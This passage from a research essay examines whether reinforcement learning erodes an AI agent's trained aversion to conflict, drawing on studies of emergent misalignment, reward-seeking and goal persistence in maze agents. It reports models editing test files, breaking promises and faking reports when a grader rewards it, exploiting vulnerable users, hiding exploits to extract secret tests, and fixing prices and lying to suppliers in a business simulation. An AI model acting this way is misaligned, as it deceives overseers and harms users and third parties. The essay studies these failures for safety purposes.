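The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. One difference is that MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had read about the tricks before RL and may already have connected them with bad character, whereas GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 discovered theirs by trial and error. Prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found broad effects from a simple reward for wrong answers.

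The variety of the training tasks may matter too. A model that repeats one trick thousands of times could learn to cheat in general, while a model that needs a different trick for each task might learn separate techniques. This explanation came after the results and is hard to distinguish from the possibility that the RL was too weak to cause a broader change. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also trained models on four different kinds of exploitable task and found that the strategies they learned were not always narrow.

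RL tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) found that RL favours solutions to a new task that stay close to the original policy. Models forgot more when their behaviour on the new task had moved further from that policy, as measured by KL divergence.

This protection could be limited for a conflict-averse model, because training has to change its policy more. Suppose training in the Hawk–Dove game ends with an agent playing Hawk 99% of the time. The KL divergence between its old and new policies is about 0.64 if it started at 50%, and about 4.5, or seven times as much, if it started at 1%. If Shenfeld and colleagues' finding applies to dispositions as well as to knowledge and skills, the agent that was more averse to conflict would change more elsewhere. This would fit the pattern in Schreiber and Goldstein's results, but not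 the one in OpenAI's RL experiment.

The way researchers test models can also make findings appear to conflict. Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless data into training prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that much of this disagreement came from the standard test, whose results changed substantially when the prompts were longer.

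### Changes that ordinary tests miss

Besides erosion and narrowing, training can produce a model that behaves well on standard tests but badly on unrelated subjects when the prompt resembles its training data, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 25% when the model was instructed to format each answer as Python code.

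Further training on good behaviour did not reliably remove the misbehaviour that followed fine-tuning on insecure code. After training on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a model could look aligned on standard questions but still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code.

Competitive training could leave a similar trace. Suppose A's agent learns to hold out in contract disputes and a developer then asks it about a border dispute. The agent might show its original restraint when the dispute is described in ordinary language, but hold out as it learned to in training when the description includes offers, deadlines and a reservation price, with far more at stake than in a lawsuit. A developer who used only the ordinary description would wrongly conclude that the agent had lost its conflict aversion only in contract disputes. Diplomats and generals bargain with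 offers and deadlines, so these cues could easily appear in real use.

### What to expect from a model trained to win

RL on one kind of contest seems most likely to weaken conflict aversion in that contest and in similar situations. Jiao and colleagues' result suggests that it could also make models somewhat more selfish elsewhere. It seems less likely to make them hostile in general, because RL has not consistently produced broad misalignment, but the risk may be greater in large models and long training runs. These predictions about conflict are extrapolated from evidence on selfishness, dishonesty and cheating.

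Competitive training in contract talks could make an agent with a conflict-averse value more aggressive in every dispute or only in those talks. It would affect every dispute if the agent used the same *c* in all of them and training lowered it. Separate rules for lawsuits and border disputes could fail separately, so losing one might leave the other intact. But the agent could also keep its general value and learn an exception for contract talks, and the value would still guide it elsewhere. Rewards from contract talks alone cannot determine whether training lowers *c* or teaches an exception.

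Developers may be able to keep competitive behaviour within the contest being trained. They could include other kinds of dispute in the training data and apply a KL penalty to the model's responses to those disputes, much as *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* did to keep bad advice within one area. Broad training on good behaviour may also help. OpenAI reports that RL on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

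Another approach is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this prevented cheating from leading to wider misalignment. For a negotiating agent, developers might describe the talks as an exercise in which both sides have agreed to bargain as hard as they can. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could later trigger misalignment, even if their meaning was the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own responses, as it does in RL, but it did not disappear. An agent trained this way might keep its restraint in most disputes but lose it when someone describes a real dispute as an exercise.

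## Training on tasks that have no opponent

Most of the RL that developers apply to language models involves no opponent. The model fixes a bug or solves a maths problem, and a grader checks the result. This training doesn't reward beating anyone, but it could still weaken conflict aversion. Agents at work meet people and other agents who want the same resources or object to what they are doing, and rewarding task completion discourages an agent from stopping to deal with them.

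Nobody appears to have measured conflict aversion before and after training on tasks that have no opponent. The closest evidence concerns whether models keep refusing harmful requests and whether they come to put their grader ahead of the people they work for.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Earlier training had taught the models to refuse such requests, and further training in which every request got a helpful answer weakened that habit.

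The same thing happens when developers train models to act as agents. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models from several families, trained on harmless-looking agent tasks in several domains, became less likely to refuse harmful ones. They could still refuse, and did so when the researchers inserted a suitable prefix at the start of the agent's response. A simple classifier that read the agent's internal activations gave low readings when the agent failed to refuse and much higher ones with the prefix. The fine-tuning seems to have stopped something from triggering the refusal. The same could happen to a decision procedure whose cue no longer appears.

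Refusals are an imperfect proxy for conflict aversion. A refusal ends the task, so training a model to complete every task directly trains it not to refuse. A conflict-averse model can usually still complete the task in another way. For example, A's agent can settle with B and still get $400. Refusals are also responses to a user's request, whereas an agent may start a conflict that nobody requested. If a model stops refusing, it will probably escalate more readily when its user orders it to, but that does not establish that it will escalate without being told to.

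*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared four fine-tuned models, some trained on data from agents that had been prompted to misbehave and others on harmless data. All four got worse by similar amounts on standard tests of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and hazardous knowledge, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. A developer could not have told from the drop in standard scores which model would act badly.

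### Rewards that allow harm without requiring it

Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether safety training holds up under RL when harmful behaviour is one way to earn a high reward. They trained 11 chat models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings:

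- In Therapy Talk, the model counsels people with an ongoing problem, such as substance abuse.
- In Action Advice, a general-purpose assistant advises people who are thinking of doing something harmful for the first time.
- In Political Question-Answer, people with different ideologies ask about politics, and the model should stay balanced.

The reward was another language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. Half the users in each setting were "gameable", meaning they preferred responses that would harm them in the long run. In one exchange, an aspiring fashion model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot encouraged it. A stressed new parent who was wary of smoking got sensible advice about other ways to cope.

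The models could also earn the reward without exploiting anyone, by pleasing gameable users in harmless ways such as asking them questions about themselves. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, and recorded the largest gap during training.

Larger models exploited gameable users much less in Therapy Talk but more in the other two settings. The table shows how the largest gap correlated with model size, general capability and scores on four safety benchmarks. A correlation of +1 would mean that models with higher scores always exploited users more, and −1 that they always exploited them less. On the safety benchmarks, a higher score means a safer model.

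| | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political Question-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Lack of discrimination (DiscrimEval) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Ethical conduct in text games (Machiavelli) | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

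Therapy Talk and Action Advice pose similar problems, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to find out why model size had opposite effects in the two. Casting the assistant as a therapist alone removed the link between size and exploitation. Adding explicit notes that some users were vulnerable moved the result slightly further toward larger models being safer, but not reliably. Larger models became clearly safer only when the researchers also made the two kinds of user write in the same style. Larger models were apparently better both at following explicit cues that called for care and at noticing when a user's tone invited flattery.

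Conflict aversion could depend on the setting in a similar way. A large model might hold back in a scenario described as a dangerous standoff, yet learn from small signs in another agent's messages that that agent will give way under pressure. Eshuijs and colleagues did not study anything like this, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading models.

In these settings, the models learned to go along with the user. A counsellor who encourages a client's drinking avoids an argument, so the training made the models less safe by rewarding something close to submissiveness. A model averse to all disagreement might have given in even sooner. This is another reason for developers to train aversion to destructive conflict in particular, since an agent must also be able to say no to its own user.

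### Why safety tests predicted so little

With only 11 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.6 could easily be chance. Scores on the jailbreak and Machiavelli benchmarks before RL did not correlate more strongly than that with how much models exploited users after RL in any setting, so neither benchmark was a reliable predictor. The jailbreak benchmark measures how firmly a model refuses when prompts are designed to get past its refusals. The Machiavelli benchmark, which seems closer to conflict aversion, measures how models trade off reward against ethics in text adventures.

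The sycophancy benchmark worked well in Action Advice, where the model had to infer from the user's style what the user wanted to hear, which is roughly what the benchmark measures. The discrimination benchmark had statistically significant results in two settings, but they pointed in opposite directions, much as the results for model size did. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that a benchmark is useful only where the way a model games the reward resembles what the benchmark tests.

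Testing the models in the training settings before RL did not help much either in predicting which ones would learn to exploit users. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no exploitation gap. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models exploited users far less than the smallest models throughout training. The 4-billion-parameter model's gap did not increase for the first half of training, then rose sharply and overtook those of the two smallest models. Eshuijs and colleagues also sampled 100 responses from each model before RL. The gap in those responses had no significant correlation with size, capability or sycophancy in any setting, so it did not show the pattern that emerged after training.

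A developer could therefore test a model before task training and again halfway through, find it perfectly restrained both times, and still end up with a model that had lost its restraint. Geodesic's toy model of rare actions would produce the same pattern.

### Learning from the model's own responses

Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the larger models' resistance to a "safety buffer". They used GRPO, an on-policy method, so the model learns only from responses it has just produced. If safety training has made harmful responses very rare, the reward has few of them to reinforce, as with an agent that hardly ever plays Hawk.

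To check that the buffer came from safety training rather than size, they put two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no chat or safety training, through the same RL in Therapy Talk. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, whereas chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. This is among the more encouraging results for conflict aversion because it shows that a disposition from an earlier training stage can keep a model from learning behavior that a later stage rewards.

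Off-policy training uses responses the model didn't generate, such as another model's transcripts. These can include harmful behaviour the model would never have tried, so off-policy training bypasses the buffer. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO for all of their training, so their experiments are more direct evidence for the buffer than for the contrast with off-policy methods.

The method used by Williams and colleagues, who designed the original versions of these settings, is an intermediate case. They collected 160 conversations at a time from the model itself and trained it on the ten best and ten worst. If one unusual, harmful response ranks in the top ten, it makes up a tenth of the good examples. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this method gives rare strategies a better chance than GRPO does, because GRPO compares only a handful of responses to the same prompt.

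The buffer also depends on the length of training. Each of their models wrote 3,000 responses over a full run (300 steps, two prompts per step and five responses per prompt). A kind of harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have had about a 74% chance of never appearing in that run. In a run with ten million responses, it would appear about 1,000 times even if its probability never rose, and the reward could then reinforce it. A buffer that holds in a short experiment may therefore fail in a long commercial run, unless a KL penalty or continued safety training keeps the probability of such responses low.

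Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to settle on solutions close to the original policy, which explains a different part of the protection. Suppose an agent asks a colleague 95% of the time before overwriting a shared file, and the task gets done equally well whether it asks or not. Rewarding the agent for finishing the task would not push it to ask more or less often. Training it to imitate another agent that asks only half the time would push the figure towards 50%. On-policy RL leaves much of a model's behaviour alone because it changes how often the model does things it already does, and mainly where they affect the reward.

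The strength of the training also matters in supervised fine-tuning. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its usual value, emergent misalignment fell by 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

But the changes that RL does make may be harder to undo. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that in several cases, exploits a model learned through RL lasted longer than the same exploits copied from a teacher model through supervised fine-tuning. If this holds for aggression, RL would take longer to teach an agent to push other parties aside, but the behavior would be harder to train out once learned.

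### Restraint that depends on the grader

Commercial RL runs are far longer and more varied than these experiments, and few outsiders get to study one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. The aim was to find out whether the model was becoming a reward-seeker, meaning one that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards.

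Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behavior because, as long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that cares about its developers' wishes act identically. Asking the model, or describing an invented grader in the prompt, may only make it suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the models believed by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of invented documents (memos, news articles, training manuals) in which the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred the opposite. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI systems responded. Any difference in behavior between the two copies therefore measured whether the model followed the grader's preferences or those of the users or developers.

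When the documents in an earlier attempt described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it, so the researchers could not tell whom the models were trying to please. They therefore gave two parties opposed preferences. The method then mostly identified the right party in test models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership.

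For o3, they began with coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, later versions changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at learning from documents.

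One test of honesty is a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

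The late version was more dishonest than the early one when it believed dishonesty was rewarded, and more honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. A test in which the model faked regulatory reports showed the same pattern. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, and the early version broke its promise well over 40% of the time. The extra RL therefore most clearly changed how much the behaviour depended on the grader.

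Reading the models' reasoning might not have revealed the change. In separate tests of reward-seeking, the early and late versions each wrote about their grader in roughly 30% of transcripts.

RL that taught models to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. In the research described earlier, models from these two families showed almost no wider misconduct after similar training, so a model can pass tests of misconduct while becoming much more responsive to its grader's preferences.

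It is not clear how general this is. The o3 result comes from a single run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its RL on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents to work, and they warn that a poor set-up could also produce a null result on a new model.

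A reward-seeking agent that believes its grader rewards settling will settle, perhaps more reliably than an agent with a modest *c*. But reward-seeking undermines the assumption that a developer has instilled anything that could last. If A's agent settled with B only because it expected a good score, the next stage of training would have no value to wear down. The agent would only need to notice that the new grader rewards winning. Its restraint could disappear within a few training steps, and return just as quickly whenever it thought it was being graded for restraint.

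Reward-seeking would also undermine the usual remedy for an aggressive model, which is to train it to hold back. A reward-seeking model would learn in which situations the grader rewards holding back, and developers could not predict how it would behave in a real crisis with no sign of a grader.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions, and conflict aversion seems a good candidate. One copy of a negotiating agent would read that its developers want it to settle disputes but its grader rewards winning them. Another copy would read that its developers want it to win and its grader rewards settling. If the agent valued avoiding conflict for its own sake, both copies should settle at similar rates. If it deferred to its developers, the first copy would settle more, and if it sought reward, the second would. Running the test on versions saved before, during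 and after competitive training would show whether the agent's reasons for restraint had changed, even where its behaviour had not.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that Apollo Research developed with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them. A reward-seeking strategy works in almost any task, while a trick such as overwriting a test file works only in tasks that have a test file.

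A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to use a task-specific trick as to work out what its grader wants, and both strategies earn the same reward. Suppose also that a full training run multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1,000 if the strategy applies throughout. With one type of task, training reinforces both equally, so the trick stays 100 times as likely. With ten types, each trick applies in only a tenth of the run, so training roughly doubles its odds (the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2). Working out what the grader wants applies to every task, so its odds still rise by a factor of 1,000, and it ends up five times as likely as the trick. With three types, the two strategies end up equally likely.

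*Physics of RL*, a separate analysis of a toy model, similarly finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it starts out much rarer. These results come from simple mathematical models, and the o3 run is at most consistent with them, because Højmark and colleagues could not vary how diverse its training was.

The same reasoning applies to whether later training narrows conflict aversion or erodes it. Suppose an agent trained on contracts, supplier disputes, scheduling and shared computing resources, and restraint lowered its reward in each. To narrow its aversion, it would have to learn a separate exception for each task, whereas a lower *c* would work for all of them, so varied training should favour erosion. Conversely, varied training in which fighting usually lowered reward would favour a general reluctance to fight over a list of rules.

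### How task rewards could reach conflict aversion

Suppose A's agent has to produce a report tonight from a database that A shares with B, but B's agent has locked the database for a long job. If A's agent waits, it has a 70% chance of finishing on time. If it kills B's job, the chance rises to 95%, but B loses a day's work and may retaliate tomorrow by cutting off A's access. The reward is 1 if the report is on time and 0 otherwise.

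Killing the job earns 0.25 more reward on average, so RL reinforces it. The reward has no term for B, and B's agent is not an opponent in any game. The retaliation comes after the episode has ended, so it doesn't affect the reward. If B's agent could cut off access at once and A's report then failed, waiting would earn more on average once the chance of this exceeded about 26%. Retaliators in the Hawk–Dove game likewise support restraint only if they respond while the agent is still collecting reward.

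Asking permission or yielding to someone else's objection lowers reward in the same way. If such a clash came up in one task out of 100, an agent that always waited would lose only 0.0025 per task on average, and its developer would hardly notice in its scores. But whenever the clash does come up and only some of GRPO's attempts kill the job, those attempts still have the full advantage of 0.25, so rarity slows the learning without weakening the update from each clash.

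*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) generalizes this result to agents that balance a task against another objective. It compares agents that always put the task first, agents that add up the two objectives with fixed weights, and agents that learn the balance from experience. An agent with a fixed *c* is in the second group. In a sandbox where only success at the task counts, selection favours agents that always put the task first, whatever objectives their designers gave them, because selection acts only on what an agent does. It also pushes agents that learn the balance towards always putting the task first. This is where selection leads if nothing opposes it, but a real training run may stop long before then or include a KL penalty.

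Restraint could also fade in tasks where nobody else is present, through the kind of accidental correlation that Soubki and colleagues studied. An agent that stops to check whether anyone objects will sometimes run out of time. If checking coincided with failure often enough, training would make the agent check less, even when someone did have an objection.

The correlation need not be negative, because a careful agent may avoid mistakes that would have made the task fail. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward can only select among the motives a model tries out, and discusses the idea that training reinforces the motives behind a successful response as well as the response. On this view, if an agent usually finishes its work while taking other parties into account, ordinary task training would strengthen its concern for them. A developer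 could encourage this by making considerate attempts common at the start and giving them a fair chance of succeeding, for instance by allowing the agent enough time to wait for B's job.

There is good evidence that task rewards make models cut corners. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists shortcuts that current systems routinely take to score well, including writing the expected test answers into their code, training on the test set and playing down problems. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the research group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. These shortcuts deceive whoever set the task, but they do not show an agent harming a third party that stands in its way or getting into a fight that leaves everyone worse off.

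In 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in commercial settings, reported results from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with rival machines, lied to suppliers and failed to pay refunds it had promised to customers. Its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so its ruthlessness may have come from its training or from following those instructions. Price-fixing also prevents a price war, so an agent that disliked costly conflict might have proposed it too, even though customers would pay more.

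To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training, an experimenter could have the model run the same business before and after task training, under both the original instruction and a milder one, such as to earn a reasonable profit and stay on good terms with competitors. If the later version started more price wars than the earlier one even under the mild instruction, task training would be the likely cause. If the two versions differed only under the original instruction, training might just have made the model better at following instructions.

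## Maze agents that keep an earlier goal through a second round of training

A developer who instils conflict aversion before competitive training is relying on the early value to survive the later training. Maze experiments from May 2026 tested whether this happens in much simpler agents. Researchers trained 298 small neural networks to reach objects such as a red cross, some on one goal and others on two in succession. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects. Agents trained on two goals often still went after objects that resembled their first goal.

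### The mazes and the choices

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which about a fifth of the squares are walls. The agent sees a picture of the whole grid, moves one square at a time, and earns a reward for reaching the goal object. The layout keeps changing, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

Each training goal combined one of three colours (black, blue or red) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). One-stage agents trained on a single combination. Two-stage agents trained on one combination for 3 million steps, then on another for 3 million more. In some runs the maze also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal.

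For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put two objects in a maze and recorded how often the agent reached each one or neither. An agent trained without distractors had never seen two objects in the same maze.

The researchers scored each agent's preferences with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one object's score is 400 points above another's, the agent is expected to choose it ten times as often. Reaching neither object counts as an option with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent tends to ignore the object.

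To test the scores, the researchers calculated them from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No set of scores can fit circular preferences, such as cross over ring, ring over plus and plus over cross, so the agents seem to have had fairly consistent rankings that applied to new combinations. However, many of the predictions were probably easy, because the agents ignored most objects.

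An agent could produce the same consistent ranking just by moving towards anything that looks like a cross, so the ranking does not establish that the agent has a value in the sense used for conflict aversion. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to make the preferred object harder to reach and see whether the agent weighed the added difficulty.

### What lasted from the first stage

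One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. Afterwards it valued crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained only on red crosses did not have those preferences.

The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. To measure the effect of an early blue goal, for example, the researchers compared agents whose first goal was blue with agents trained identically except that their first goal was a different colour. Features that appeared only in the first goal ended up with much higher scores than in the comparison agents.

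When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. An agent that trained on one red shape and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Its preference for red already led it to the new goal, so it learned less about the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking."

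The order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature. Crosses, in particular, often scored much lower if they were the second goal. Without a shared feature, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

This could protect conflict aversion. If competitive training mostly involves disputes in which settling earns more reward than holding out, an agent that already dislikes fighting will earn high rewards from the start. Training may then strengthen the aversion and leave the agent with little reason to learn a more calculating approach. The protection disappears if holding out earns more, because the aversion no longer helps the agent earn reward.

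The agents may also have kept the earlier goal because they had become less able to learn, which would be less encouraging. Neural networks can lose some of this ability as training goes on, and the researchers say their findings on early and new values are consistent with such a loss. But the two-stage agents usually recovered quickly after the goal changed, so they could still learn the new task.

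### Predicting the result of two stages

The researchers also developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, which determine a value for each colour and shape. An object's value *v* is the sum of its colour and shape values, and the agent pursues a lone object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)).

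The method then simulates training on these ten numbers. Each step makes the agent more likely to pursue the goal, until the goal's value reaches a ceiling. The ceiling exists because the simulated objective also rewards a little randomness.

As a simplified example, suppose the ceiling is 1, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. If the second goal is a red cross, its value starts at 0.5 because red is already at 0.5. Training then adds the 0.5 needed to reach the ceiling, divided equally between red and cross.

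| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

This reproduces all the main findings. Diamond keeps its value in the second row because the second stage doesn't change it. Red grows stronger, cross gains only half as much as it would have without the first stage, and reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes.

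The full method also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. By these estimates, training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the new value on the shape, compared with only 44% for training on a red diamond. Persistence is slightly imperfect, since a blue diamond loses about 0.08 points of value for every point a red cross gains, even though no blue diamonds appear in the training.

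The researchers compared the method with simpler versions of it. The table gives the average prediction error, measured as KL divergence from the agents' actual choices, so lower is better.

| Method | All agents | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, after fitting to agents without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
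| Ignoring the first stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Treating every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Ignoring the first stage of training made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse, so what an agent trained on mattered more than the order. Latent policy gradients correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. This fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out how often the agent reached neither object.

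### When keeping the old goal has a cost

In the basic experiments, the first goal, a blue diamond, is absent from the second stage, so an agent that would still pursue it loses no reward while training on red crosses. Competitive training, by contrast, could penalise conflict aversion repeatedly. In the contract dispute, A's agent gives up an average of $40 each time it settles.

Latent policy gradients can show how much this difference might matter. Suppose the agent in the simplified example has trained on blue diamonds until their value is 1, and then trains on red crosses. If the new mazes contain no blue diamonds, their value stays at 1, and the agent would pursue a blue diamond 73% of the time in a later test with nothing else to pursue. If every new maze contains a blue diamond as a distractor, going to it means missing the reward. The method predicts that its value will then fall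 to about zero, and that the agent would pursue it 49% of the time in the same test.

The predicted loss is also selective. If the old goal is a blue cross and the new one is a red cross, training lowers the value of blue, which distinguishes the distractor from the goal, but continues to raise the value of crosses. Competitive training might have a similar effect on a negotiating agent that has learned to be polite and to avoid lawsuits. If polite agents that risk lawsuits earn the most, the agent could lose its conflict aversion but stay polite, and a developer who judged it by its tone would miss the change.

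The experiments with distractors give this prediction some indirect support. The method assumes that training lowers the value of a distractor's features. When fitted to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the behaviour of agents trained with distractors about as well as it predicted behaviour overall. But this result averages over many combinations of goals and distractors and does not isolate agents whose old goal became a distractor, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a goal fades when pursuing it reduces reward.

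Some evidence from a language model suggests that RL affects penalised traits differently from traits that have no bearing on reward. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model through 20 steps of RL on maths problems. Features that were initially correlated with wrong answers generally weakened, and most of the change happened within about five steps. Features with no initial link to the reward stayed close to their starting levels overall, though some shifted temporarily. These features were activation patterns chosen for their correlation with reward, and a value may not behave the same way.

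Even a trait that doesn't affect reward can become more or less common, as in Geodesic's toy models. Geodesic lists whether such traits persist in language models as an open question. It proposes training a model to do a task with some irrelevant habit, then checking whether the habit survives RL.

### How quickly a penalised rule gives way

*Alignment by Socialization* examines the harder case, in which later training rewards breaking a rule every time the rule applies. Its simplest learner counts how often each action has been rewarded in a situation and acts in proportion to those counts. If the learner starts with one imaginary reward for each action, then after *m* rewards for following the rule and *n* for breaking it, it breaks the rule with probability

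(1 + *n*)/(2 + *m* + *n*).

Suppose A's agent learned this way and earlier training had rewarded it for settling in 1,000 disputes. It would take another 1,000 disputes that rewarded holding out before the agent held out half the time. But after only 37 of those, it would more likely than not have held out at least once. With 100 earlier disputes instead of 1,000, that would take only 12. Ten times as much early training therefore makes the agent's general tendency to settle last ten times as long, but delays the first lapse only about threefold.

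Running many copies of the agent makes the first lapse come even sooner. With 100 copies and enough early training, it comes about ten times sooner. This matters for conflict aversion because carrying out a single threat could do enormous damage.

All this assumes that the learner never forgets. A learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result will break the rule at least half the time after at most seven contrary rewards, however long its earlier training lasted.

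The same paper tested small neural networks with and without replay, which means continuing to train on earlier experiences alongside new ones. The networks first trained in an environment that, in some situations, never rewarded breaking the rule. They met each situation about 139 times there, then moved to an environment that always rewarded breaking the rule.

| Network | Later exposures per situation | Chance of breaking the rule |
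|---|---|---|
| Predicts which action is rewarded, no replay | 3.5 | Over 97% |
| Predicts which action is rewarded, full replay | 21 | 12% |
| Trained by RL, no replay | 10 | 100% |
| Trained by RL, full replay | 21 | 0% |

Common RL methods for language models train on the model's latest responses, so they are closer to the networks trained without replay. A developer could imitate replay by mixing disputes that reward restraint into competitive training. The agent's restraint would then last partly because training still rewarded it, so competitive training would no longer test whether the disposition could survive without that reward.

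Replay did not make the restraint reliable at higher stakes. Before moving to the second environment, the RL networks always followed the rule in the situations they had trained on. When the reward for the task was described as twice as large as any in their training, the network without replay broke the rule 83% of the time and the one with replay 69%. Similarly, an agent could settle every ordinary contract dispute and still fight over something much more valuable.

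The paper also considers a built-in prohibition, which removes the forbidden action altogether. Later rewards cannot weaken it, but the agent also cannot learn that the prohibition was a mistake. A company, for example, may sometimes have good reason to go to court.

### From coloured shapes to costly conflict

The maze experiments used one type of vision network, one RL algorithm and at most two stages of training, with one run per agent. The researchers note that much longer training might reduce the influence of early values. Commercial language models go through more stages and begin competitive training with a lot of knowledge about conflict, whereas the maze agents started with random parameters.

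The goals were also much simpler than avoiding conflict. A red cross looks the same in every maze, and an agent can reach it alone. Conflict can be a lawsuit, a blocked supplier or a broken promise, and whether it happens depends partly on the other side. To avoid it, an agent would have to recognise features less obvious than colour and shape. An aversion tied only to lawsuits might survive a second round of training and still have no effect on other kinds of conflict.

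A closer experiment would first reward maze agents for sharing a narrow passage with another agent, then reward them only for reaching an object quickly. In one version, the second stage would contain no other agents, so keeping the earlier value would not affect the reward. In another, a second agent would often stand in the way, and giving way would slow the first agent and lower its reward. Comparing the two versions in new mazes would show how much the earlier value's persistence depends on whether keeping it lowers the reward. *Alignment by Socialization* proposes a related test on an open-weight language model, which would learn a rule of conduct from human feedback and then train on rewards for finishing tasks. The test would vary the amount of earlier training and whether replay is used.

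## Surrogate goals as a trained bargaining procedure

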